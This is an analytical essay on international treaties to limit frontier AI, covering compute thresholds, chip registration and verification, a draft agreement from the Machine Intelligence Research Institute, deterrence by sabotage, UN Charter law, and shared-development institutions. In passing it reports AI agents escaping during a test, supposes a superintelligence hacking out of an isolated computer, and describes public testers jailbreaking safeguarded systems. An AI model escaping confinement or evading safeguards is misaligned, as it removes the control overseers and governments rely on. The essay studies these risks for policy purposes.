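Critics doubt that arms control restrains the states that matter most. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States overlooks violations to protect negotiations, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The Soviet biological weapons programme is good evidence for this view. However, an analysis in War on the Rocks finds that states have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

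*International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) combined 224 studies of treaties in many fields. Only trade and finance treaties consistently worked as intended. In the other fields, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that showed potential to make treaties more effective.

That result is a reason not to assume that an AI treaty would work just because states had signed it, but it is an average. A single treaty that slows the spread of nuclear weapons could outweigh dozens of failures. The finding on enforcement may partly reflect selection, since governments most readily accept strong enforcement where they already intend to comply.

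### Does the value of superintelligence rule out a treaty?

Frontier AI seems a poor candidate for arms control because of its military value, the factor Lamberth and Scharre consider most important. A state with much better AI than its rivals might gain an advantage in every kind of warfare at once. The National Institute for Public Policy doubts that hostile states will ever limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals.

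The best reply is that a weapon does not act on its own. A warhead stays in its silo until somebody launches it, so its owner can treat it as a tool. A superintelligence that nobody could control would threaten both the state that built it and that state's enemies, and would be of no military use to either.

Coe and Vaynman's inequality shows how much depends on which of these views a government holds. Suppose a government expects superintelligence to make it dominant, so that G is 120 instead of 60. The right side rises to 23, but the left side cannot exceed 20 even if detection is certain, so no inspections would be good enough. If the government expects to lose control of the machine, G is negative and it has no reason to cheat at all. (The value of a deal, S, would also change with these beliefs, so the numbers are only an illustration.)

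*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) attributes states' acceptance of intrusive nuclear inspections to a strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Similar fear would lead governments to restrict only AI that they expect to be uncontrollable. Slightly less capable AI would be obedient and extremely useful, so every state would want to get as close to that threshold as possible. The Soviet Union also built biological weapons even though disease can spread to the army that releases it, which suggests that fear of losing control does not always deter states.

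### Chips, weights and uranium

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons works best for chips. Few companies can make the chips for frontier training, just as few plants can produce the material for a bomb. Lamberth and Scharre argue that chip controls could work even if some chips got through, because a smuggler would need a very large number of them.

Physics sets a rough minimum for the plutonium in a bomb, but the compute needed for a given level of AI performance keeps falling. Inspectors counting chips would therefore have to keep lowering their limit, whereas nuclear inspectors have used the same 8 kg threshold for plutonium for decades.

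The comparison with weapons fails for a trained model's weights, which can be copied like a bomb's blueprint but are also the working system. Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the internet in 2023, and running a finished model takes far less compute than training it. A treaty could therefore prevent a training run, but inspectors could never confirm that a state had destroyed its last copy of a model in the way they have confirmed the destruction of chemical shells. This is a strong reason to make any agreement before the training takes place.

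### Could states inspect AI without exposing too much?

AI in general seems to belong in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone. People can use the same model to write advertisements and plan an attack, and businesses and armies use AI for thousands of purposes. Lamberth and Scharre add that a state could change its software as soon as the inspectors left, much faster than it could build another missile.

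A treaty could avoid part of this difficulty by limiting very large training runs whatever their purpose. Inspectors would then have to distinguish a training run from other computing, but not a military model from a civilian one. Some Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, including conventional ones, because nobody could easily verify which warheads the missiles carried. A limit on training runs would also deny civilian users the larger models.

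An inspector in a data centre might still learn a company's trade secrets, or see military work on the same machines. Satellites can detect a large data centre but not what it is computing. Inspectors would need a way to check AI systems without seeing secrets, much as covers hid the details of warheads from New START inspectors. The technical methods for this are still mostly unproven.

### How many states must agree, and when

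An agreement is easier because only a few states can train frontier models. A treaty between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers, much as the superpowers' treaties covered most nuclear weapons. If training became cheaper, the treaty would cover a smaller share of them each year. Open equivalents of two early OpenAI systems, GPT-3 and DALL·E, appeared only 14 and 15 months after the originals.

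The leading state and its closest rival may also want different limits. China resists nuclear limits partly because it has fewer warheads. A freeze on AI could likewise preserve an American lead, which Finke puts at about seven months. A fixed cap on training compute might let China catch up, which would make Washington reluctant. But states in unequal positions can still reach a deal. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as aims, and shows that the Nixon administration pursued several at once in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

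Timing favours a ban on superintelligence, because armies give up a weapon more easily before they depend on it. The ban on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent. It let armies keep a useful substitute, as would a ban on superintelligence that left existing AI alone. But the early rules on poison gas are discouraging, because their drafters guessed wrongly about how armies would use the weapon.

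States can also leave treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and the United States gave six months' notice before leaving the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. That would give the remaining parties time to respond to new construction, but possibly not to a state that already had the chips and only had to start using them.

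An accident can end an informal limit that both sides want to keep, as the bombing of London did in 1940. AI would make accidents a more unusual problem, because a system could break a limit without anyone making a mistake at the time. A state that had promised to confine its most capable systems might find that a company's agents had escaped during a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Prompt notifications like those under New START would help other governments distinguish an escape from an attack, but only if the company had noticed the escape.

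## Verifying and enforcing an international limit on AI development

A treaty limiting AI would need ways for governments to check on each other and to stop any that cheated. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted such a treaty, with fifteen articles, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their proposal has no legal force, and they acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist, but they want a text ready in case that changes.

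### The draft agreement

Under Article I of the draft, each party would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so, and not to permit activities that "materially advance" towards it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could prove in time that an AI meets this definition, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

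The United States and China would be the only initial members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. In an emergency its director could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would last only 30 days unless the council approved it. The two governments would also have to bring everyone else into the agreement or restrain them. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

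The limits depend on training compute.

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²² FLOP, nobody would need permission.
- Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train one further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

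The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

States in the agreement would have 120 days to register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Registered chips would have to stay in declared buildings under monitoring, although companies could still own them and use them remotely. Inspectors would monitor chip factories, and states in the agreement would normally refuse to sell AI chips to those outside it.

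The draft agreement would ban or monitor research on making general-purpose AI more capable, making training cheaper, spreading training over many sites or improving AI chips. Parties could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

If a government suspected a secret project, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, this draft would require the council to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious flaw because those are the two countries whose compliance most needs checking. The draft only partly compensates for it by giving both governments everything the technical body learns and letting them use their own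 intelligence services.

Confidentiality agreements could not stop employees from reporting violations. Retaliation against those who did would itself break the treaty, and other parties would offer them and their families asylum.

### What sixteen chips can do

An H100 can perform nearly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, sixteen chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵.

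10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or about five years. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer evading the limit would finish sooner by using 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but twice as fast, and by keeping the chips busy half the time.

| Useful operations per second, per chip | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
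|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹⁴ | 36 days | 1 year | 10 years |
| 4 × 10¹⁴ | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 10¹⁵ (roughly the draft's assumption) | 7 days | 10 weeks | 2 years |

Sixteen unregistered chips are therefore better suited to improving an existing model than to training a large new one. Between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many are public. Someone who downloaded one could exceed the limit on further training within a few months, with too few chips to have to register them.

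Progress in algorithms weakens the chip limit quickly. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third every year. After three years, an ability that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10²². At the middle speed in the table, sixteen chips would need 67 days instead of five years. To keep the time at five years, the treaty would have to lower its limit from sixteen H100s to about 0.6 of one. Eventually it would have to cover ordinary home computers. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think nobody should.

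They want to restrict research mainly for this reason. A single discovery can also use up several years of the safety margin. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate.

### Finding the chips

Large groups of chips are both the most dangerous and the easiest to find. The table gives the draft's estimates for foreign inspectors.

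| Size in H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Satellite images | Power use | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Some help | No help | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | No help | No help | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | No help | No help | Year 2 |

The time in the last row is longer than the 120 days Article V allows for registering everything, so many states would probably miss the deadline even if they tried to comply.

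Satellites can detect large buildings, their waste heat and the power lines that supply them. Each H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 use 70 megawatts before cooling. Sixteen use 11 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Power use can also mislead inspectors if a large site needs electricity for another purpose. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter.

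Supply-chain tracking compares what states declare with chip makers' sales records. Chips are easier to track than most goods because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Sales records show who first bought a chip but not who has it now. By one estimate, smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s in one place could complete a prohibited training run in an afternoon.

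Inspectors can use existing technology to count the chips in a building, seal them and install cameras, but they can't inspect a building they don't know about. Chips could help by reporting their location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes chips that reply to signals from servers around the world, so that the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. But each chip would need a secret key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Existing chips are probably not secure enough to stop a government's engineers from extracting the key.

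### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know whether it is training a new model or running an existing one. They can ask the operator to declare each job, then repeat a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust and add up the computing time that the declared jobs used. Any computing time left unaccounted for must be too little for a prohibited training run.

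Ruling out a hidden training run requires very accurate accounts of how a data centre's chips are used. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 87.6 million chip-hours a year. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours, or 0.8% of the year's total. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 99% of the year's computing to rule out one such run. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem at large reprocessing plants.

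*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a working paper mostly by RAND researchers, examines three technical ways to check the operator's declarations.

- Security features inside the chip could log what it does. They would reveal the most, but a state might not trust a chip that its rival had designed or made, and owners might have to replace insecure ones.
- Devices on the cables between chips could copy the data passing through and compare it with the declared job. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware.
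- Power meters and other sensors could estimate how much computing took place in total. Inspectors would still have to detect code or data that somebody had designed to make a false declaration look correct.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but they expect states could get around all three methods until engineers have done much more work. They also studied only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so their findings offer little support for a limit of sixteen chips.

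Scher and Thiergart prefer a simpler method, restricting what the chips can do instead of observing what they do. Chips training a model together must exchange far more data than chips answering questions. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the building. The chips could then serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run, and inspectors would not need to see any code. A training method that needed less communication would defeat this limit, which is another reason the draft restricts research.

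If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, Article VII would require the owner to switch them off. That is a sensible default, but it could be very expensive at first. According to Scher and Thiergart, most verification methods need years of development, and until then the alternative would be to keep inspectors in the building at all times.

The draft also deals much better with training than with use. It acknowledges that checking whether an existing model is doing dangerous research would be harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one. In August 2025 it treated this as a problem that could wait, because existing models did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer. Since then METR has attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI itself. An agreement signed now would probably have to limit what companies may do with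 the models they already have, and the draft has no detailed rules for that.

### People as a source of evidence

Interviews, whistleblowers and spies need no new technology, and unlike satellites they can reveal a small project or a forbidden experiment.

American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and look for inconsistencies in their accounts. However, the draft would let the researcher's own government supervise the interview, which might prevent misconduct by the interviewers but would also discourage honest answers. Whistleblowers are more useful if many people know about a violation and some of them fear superintelligence. A military project with a few loyal employees might have no whistleblowers. Intelligence services can look for undeclared sites, but other governments may be unable to verify their reports, and the services may not want to reveal how they know.

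Baker and colleagues therefore recommend using all six methods together. If each independently had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, all six would miss it one time in 64. Real methods would not be fully independent, however. Loyal employees, for instance, would weaken both interviews and whistleblowing, because both rely on somebody being willing to talk.

### Penalties, from lost benefits to force

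The mildest penalty is losing the benefits of membership. States outside the agreement could not buy AI chips from members, and members could stop them from renting chips or using AI services over the internet. This would matter to a country that wants AI for its economy but cannot make its own chips.

Members could next impose sanctions, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. These usually work slowly and sometimes fail. North Korea, for example, has kept its nuclear weapons despite years of UN sanctions.

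The council could also require a violator to give up hardware, and members could refuse to sell it chips or the machines to make them. Because chips last only a few years, this would gradually reduce the country's computing power. It would not stop a country that already had 10,000 H100s and needed about a day to break the limit.

None of these penalties would work well against the United States or China. Each could veto UN sanctions and any Executive Council finding against itself. The most credible penalty for either would be the other resuming its own AI development, which the agreement is meant to prevent.

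Article XII authorises "Protective Actions", including sabotage by hackers, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A party would need credible evidence of a forbidden project. It would have to act proportionately, limit harm to civilians where practical, explain publicly what it was doing and stop once the threat had ended. Except in emergencies, it would have to try milder measures first. It would not need anyone else's permission to take these actions, although it would need the council's consensus to send inspectors into a suspected data centre.

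*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states threaten to disable any rival's attempt to achieve dominance through AI, without waiting for a treaty. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and models it on nuclear deterrence. Rivals would carry out the threat because they would be in danger whether the country kept control of its system or lost it. The paper dismisses a voluntary moratorium because armies want the capabilities it would forbid, and argues that states will break a treaty backed by neither verification nor the threat of force.

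The response would escalate from spying to covert sabotage of training, then open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then missile strikes, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrent already exists, because a data centre above ground cannot withstand modern missiles and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build. To make the deterrent more stable, they want governments to explain in advance what would provoke each response, place data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that rivals do not attack ordinary AI services by mistake.

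The strongest argument for deterrence is that a threat takes effect as soon as a rival believes it, while a treaty takes years to negotiate. But deterrence requires each side to recognise a dangerous project in time, which is harder than detecting a missile launch. METR needed weeks to judge how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, even with the company's cooperation. A rival government would have worse evidence and a strong incentive to assume the worst. An attack would also come too late if the model's weights were already stored elsewhere.

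### Sabotage and force under the UN Charter

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, in force since 1945, forbids states from using or threatening force against each other. The main exceptions are force that the Security Council has authorised and self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs".

Spying on a data centre is not a use of force, although it usually breaks the target country's laws. Covertly sabotaging a training run is harder to classify because it may damage nothing physical. To decide whether a cyberattack is a use of force, lawyers commonly compare its scale and effects with those of a conventional attack. By that standard, sabotaging a training run is probably not force, though it may still be unlawful interference in another state's affairs. An attack that wrecked a power plant would be much closer to force, and a missile strike would plainly be force.

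Self-defence is a weak justification for such a strike, since training a model is not an armed attack. Many governments accept that a state may act before an imminent attack, but the traditional test requires a need for self-defence that leaves "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". That test comes from a dispute over the burning of the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, arguing that Iraq would use it to make bombs. The Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter. Bombing a data centre because it might one day produce a superintelligence would be a similar case.

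A government could reply that with superintelligence there may be no later chance to act. Some states, including Britain, consider whether they would have another chance when they judge how imminent an attack is. This argument has some force against a country that means to use superintelligence as a weapon, but much less against one that is only careless, because it is not planning an attack.

The draft agreement invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter and asserts that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. A treaty can't change the Charter in this way, because Article 103 gives the Charter priority over other agreements, and a treaty does not bind states that have not joined it. Parties could consent to inspections, and probably to the remote disabling of their chips, but it is doubtful that consent given years earlier could justify bombing a country whose government now objects. Scher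 and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 as precedents. These show that states are willing to take such action, but not that it is legal.

Deterrence raises another legal problem because it relies on threats. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. A government that announced it would bomb any data centre above a certain size might therefore breach Article 2(4) of the UN Charter even if it never attacked one.

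A treaty would improve the legal case for sabotage that causes no physical damage. Under the customary rules on state responsibility, a state injured by another's breach of an obligation may respond with proportionate countermeasures that would otherwise be unlawful, provided they do not involve force. Without a treaty, a country that trains a very large model generally breaks no obligation to its rivals, so they have no grounds for countermeasures. If the country had agreed not to train such a model, disrupting the training run without physical damage might be a lawful countermeasure.

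### Leaving the agreement, and ending it

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, in force since 1980, lets a state leave a treaty under the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, a state generally cannot withdraw unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify leaving, under strict conditions. Finke thinks the most likely such change for an AI treaty is that a country outside it becomes able to overtake its members.

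The draft agreement would last indefinitely, but a party could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During the notice period, it would have to hand over or disable its registered chips and chip-making equipment. Otherwise, a country with 100,000 H100s could have a new frontier model less than two weeks after leaving, since at the draft's assumed speed those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. Other parties could still take Protective Actions against the country after it left.

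A government that believed its supreme interests were at stake might well refuse to give up its chips. Scher and colleagues mention stronger guarantees, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, or data centres in third countries. Finke assumes that no such device will exist and that a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. If so, a demanding exit clause could backfire, because a government that feels trapped may cheat instead of leaving openly.

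The two proposals also differ on who decides when development can resume. Under the draft, the Executive Council would decide by consensus. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, experts agree that the methods work, controls on misuse are strong, and a cautious, internationally monitored project exists. Either the United States or China could keep the ban in place forever by refusing to agree.

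Finke would let the agreement end after five years unless the parties chose otherwise. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. But developers could spend the five years preparing to race once it ended.

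Disagreement would therefore preserve the ban under the draft but could end it under Finke's plan. The draft's default is better if superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe. Governments may be more willing to sign Finke's plan, since none would have to give a rival a permanent veto over its own technology.

Conditions based on safety tests could be misleading. Finke describes an AI system with new safeguards that testers attacked for 3,000 hours. No tester got harmful output in all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

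### Objections and replies

Secret projects worry both critics and supporters of a limit. Scher and colleagues reply that a large one would need many chips and people, so a determined intelligence service would probably notice it. They concede that registering chips may not be enough if a government deliberately undermines its own search, and that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work unnoticed on a different approach to AI. Their reply is convincing for frontier training as companies do it in 2026, but it would fail if somebody found a method that needed far less computing power.

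Leaks are a danger because inspectors would see the training code and data of every permitted run above 10²² FLOP. The draft would require logs of everything inspectors looked at and forbid them to bring storage devices or take data away, but it acknowledges that some sensitive information might still get out. The risk is greater for countries other than the United States and China, since the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to those two governments.

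Each government could also use the register of chips to learn exactly where to strike. Coe and Vaynman blame this kind of vulnerability for the rarity of arms control. Here the vulnerability is partly deliberate, because Scher and colleagues want the chips in known places so that others can disable them if a party cheats. A government that doubted its rival's intentions might refuse to sign because of this vulnerability alone.

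The paper acknowledges that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but presents it as the only way to stop algorithms from improving. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development, so governments could keep track of the most important people. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. A rule against teaching or publishing certain methods would affect many of them, and in the United States it would face a serious constitutional challenge.

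An authoritarian government could misuse the records of chips, training runs and researchers that the agreement requires. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the alternative worse, because without an agreement a handful of people at one company might control a superintelligence and hold power permanently. That argument only works if somebody could control a superintelligence, which they consider unlikely with current methods. They reply more convincingly that safeguards can reduce the danger. Baker and colleagues recommend confining verification to very large uses of computing power and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips. The first safeguard would protect ordinary researchers well, but it is hard to reconcile with a limit of sixteen chips.

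## International institutions and shared development

Under a treaty limit, each state restrains its own developers and the other states check that it does. States could instead place superintelligence under a common authority, so that no government or company had its own. Castel and Castel preferred this to a prohibition because they thought conventions restricting research would be hard to monitor. They wanted all UN members to do the research together and the law to treat the result as the common heritage of mankind, a concept from the law of the sea.

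### What common heritage means

Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, in force since 1994, governs the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. This seabed, several kilometres down, holds lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese.

- No state may claim sovereignty over this seabed, and no state, company or person may appropriate any part of it.
- Mining must benefit mankind as a whole, which includes an equitable sharing of the money.
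- States may use the area only for peaceful purposes.
- The International Seabed Authority, in Jamaica, acts on mankind's behalf and decides who may explore and mine.

The original text of 1982 went much further. A company applying to mine had to identify two areas of equal estimated value, and the Authority would keep one for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. If the Enterprise could not buy mining technology on the open market, the companies would have to sell their technology to it on fair terms. The text also capped production to protect mines on land, and it allowed three-quarters of the parties to eventually rewrite the system for everyone. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign.

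A second agreement, adopted in 1994, removed the compulsory sale of technology, the production cap and the power to rewrite the system. It also allowed small groups of states with a special interest to block decisions. For example, three of the four members elected to the Authority's council as major investors in seabed mining can stop a decision that every other member supports. Britain and Germany then joined, but the United States still has not. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. By then the Authority had approved about 30 exploration contracts but none for commercial mining, so there were no mining profits to share.

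### Minerals and inventions

The minerals existed before anyone claimed them and lay outside every country's territory, so treating them as common heritage stops mining companies from taking what nobody owns. A superintelligence would exist only because somebody had paid to build it, probably in a country whose government considered it subject to national law. Treating it as common heritage would mean taking it away from its maker.

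The seabed rules originally covered mining technology, which people had to invent, but industrial states insisted on removing that part. This is a discouraging precedent for the Castels, because a superintelligence consists almost entirely of technology.

Sharing the benefits of AI might be easier than sharing those of minerals, because one AI system can serve many countries at once, whereas two companies cannot sell the same tonne of nickel. An authority could keep the system's weights in one place, let every member use the system remotely and distribute the revenue. Sharing the weights would defeat the purpose, since each recipient would have a superintelligence of its own.

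The UN General Assembly declared the seabed common heritage in 1970, before anyone had mined it commercially, and the industrial states still objected once their companies had money at stake. AI developers already have far more at stake than the mining companies did. Common heritage therefore seems most useful as a rule, agreed before a superintelligence exists, that nobody may own one, and much less useful as a way to take one over afterwards.

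### An inspectorate, a laboratory or an owner

The main institutional models differ in how much AI development they would remove from national and private control. The Castels combined two different arrangements, joint research and licences for public and private developers.

| | Inspectorate | Joint laboratory | International ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | International Atomic Energy Agency, since 1957 | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, since 1954 | Baruch Plan of 1946, never adopted |
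| Who would hold the system | Companies and states, under inspection | The laboratory | The international authority |
| Who votes in the precedent | A board of 35 states, without a veto | Every member state, with one vote each | The authority's members, with no veto over punishment |
| Who would benefit | The owners, while other states get help with peaceful uses | The members, and others if the laboratory publishes its results | All members, on the authority's terms |

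In 2021, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman proposed an inspectorate called the International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would promote beneficial uses while trying to contain dangerous ones. *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman 2026) treats such oversight bodies as a middle course between prohibiting superintelligence and trying to teach it human values. It describes efforts to build global institutions so far as "halting, at best", and attributes the difficulty partly to states' fear of missing the benefits of AI.

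An inspectorate requires the least from states because everyone keeps their property, but for the same reason it does not end the competition between them. It would also have the same weakness as nuclear safeguards, which failed to detect Iraq's secret programme.

States could adopt the shared budget and voting rules of CERN, a popular model for a joint AI laboratory, but not its openness. CERN's convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results. Members could accept these terms easily because discoveries such as the Higgs boson have no direct commercial or military use. An AI laboratory that published its model weights would make the system it was set up to control available to any government or criminal.

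The Castels' other precedents had problems too. China is not a partner in the International Space Station, and since 2011 American law has largely barred NASA from working with the Chinese government. The Human Genome Project did include China, but in 1998 the American company Celera announced that it would finish the sequence first, and the public project had to hurry. A shared AI project could likewise end up racing a company that had not joined.

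### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson, with advisers led by David Lilienthal, concluded that inspectors alone could not stop countries from building atomic bombs. If states could legally run uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out the purpose of each one. The committee proposed that an international authority own or manage all the dangerous facilities, so that any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

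A limit on all large training runs has the same advantage, since AI inspectors would not need to establish what each model was for.

Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only after the system of control was working.

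Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then negotiate controls. He also wanted to keep the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

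The dispute over the order of steps was probably the hardest to resolve. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Soviet officials also expected an authority with a pro-American majority to serve American interests. Mistrust made agreement even harder. Stalin had already ordered an urgent effort to build a bomb, and the United States exploded two at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the negotiations.

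An AI authority would face the same problem if one country were ahead. The leader would want to keep its models until inspections worked, and its rival would not want to stop development until the leader had given them up. But today's frontier models are not superintelligent, so both countries could keep them and promise to leave building superintelligence to an authority. Such a promise would be easier to get than an agreement that required one country to give up its models.

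### How a shared project could remove the race

A developer in a race has a reason to neglect safety, because time spent on precautions may let a rival win. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman present a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its system causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures how much teams dislike a rival winning.

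Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead by an amount Δ. The leader's best choice is then

s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

If the leader chose more safety than this, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking.

With a lead of 0.3 and complete hostility between teams (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the teams would be half as pleased by a rival's safe success as by their own (e = 0.5), the chance falls to 40%. At e = 0.3 or below, the leader can choose complete safety. A shared project would reduce e by giving every member a stake in its success, and it would leave fewer competitors to overtake it.

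Castel and Castel give two more reasons for a single project. It would make war less likely between states that would otherwise build rival machines. It would also avoid giving several superintelligent machines conflicting laws and values, which the machines might resolve by rejecting them all.

### Speed, power and leaks

The race model assumes that a team with enough time can make its system safe. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, an international laboratory under no time pressure could still build an uncontrollable one, as a company racing its competitors could. It might even do so sooner, since it would combine chips and researchers now divided among competitors. The Castels themselves thought a superintelligent machine would hack its way out of an isolated computer, and international ownership of the computer would not prevent that.

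The project's charter could reduce this danger by forbidding each larger training run until researchers had shown that they could control the previous system. Someone independent of the laboratory would have to judge the evidence, because the laboratory's managers and funders would want results.

A single project would also concentrate power. Competing companies and governments limit one another, but whoever controlled the only superintelligence might face no effective opposition. Equal voting would let a coalition of small states direct the project, while a veto for the United States and China would give other members little say. The host country's army could seize the data centre. Members could divide the cryptographic keys needed to run the system, so that no country could start it alone, but engineers with physical possession of the hardware might find a way to run it without all the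 keys.

Joint projects also leak. In the early 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, where they became the basis of the country's enrichment programme. Khan's network later supplied the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan still needed years of engineering to use the stolen designs, whereas someone who stole an AI model's weights would need only enough computers to run them.

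Shared development cannot replace an enforceable limit, because without one, members could use what they learned to build a private version, and outsiders could keep racing. Shared development makes more sense as an addition to a limit, since it would offer states that give up their own projects a share in whatever turns out to be safe to build.

### What existing bodies can decide

No international body in December 2026 can license a frontier developer, inspect its data centre or stop a training run.

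| Body or proposal | Status | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open for signature since September 2024; not in force by mid-2026 | Once it is in force, its parties can recommend how to apply it |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Created by the General Assembly in August 2025 | What to publish in its yearly assessments |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Created by the same resolution | Nothing binding; governments discuss the subject |
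| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed in September 2026, not a treaty | Whatever both governments accept |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for the G20 summit of 27–28 November 2027 | Political commitments, if all members agree |

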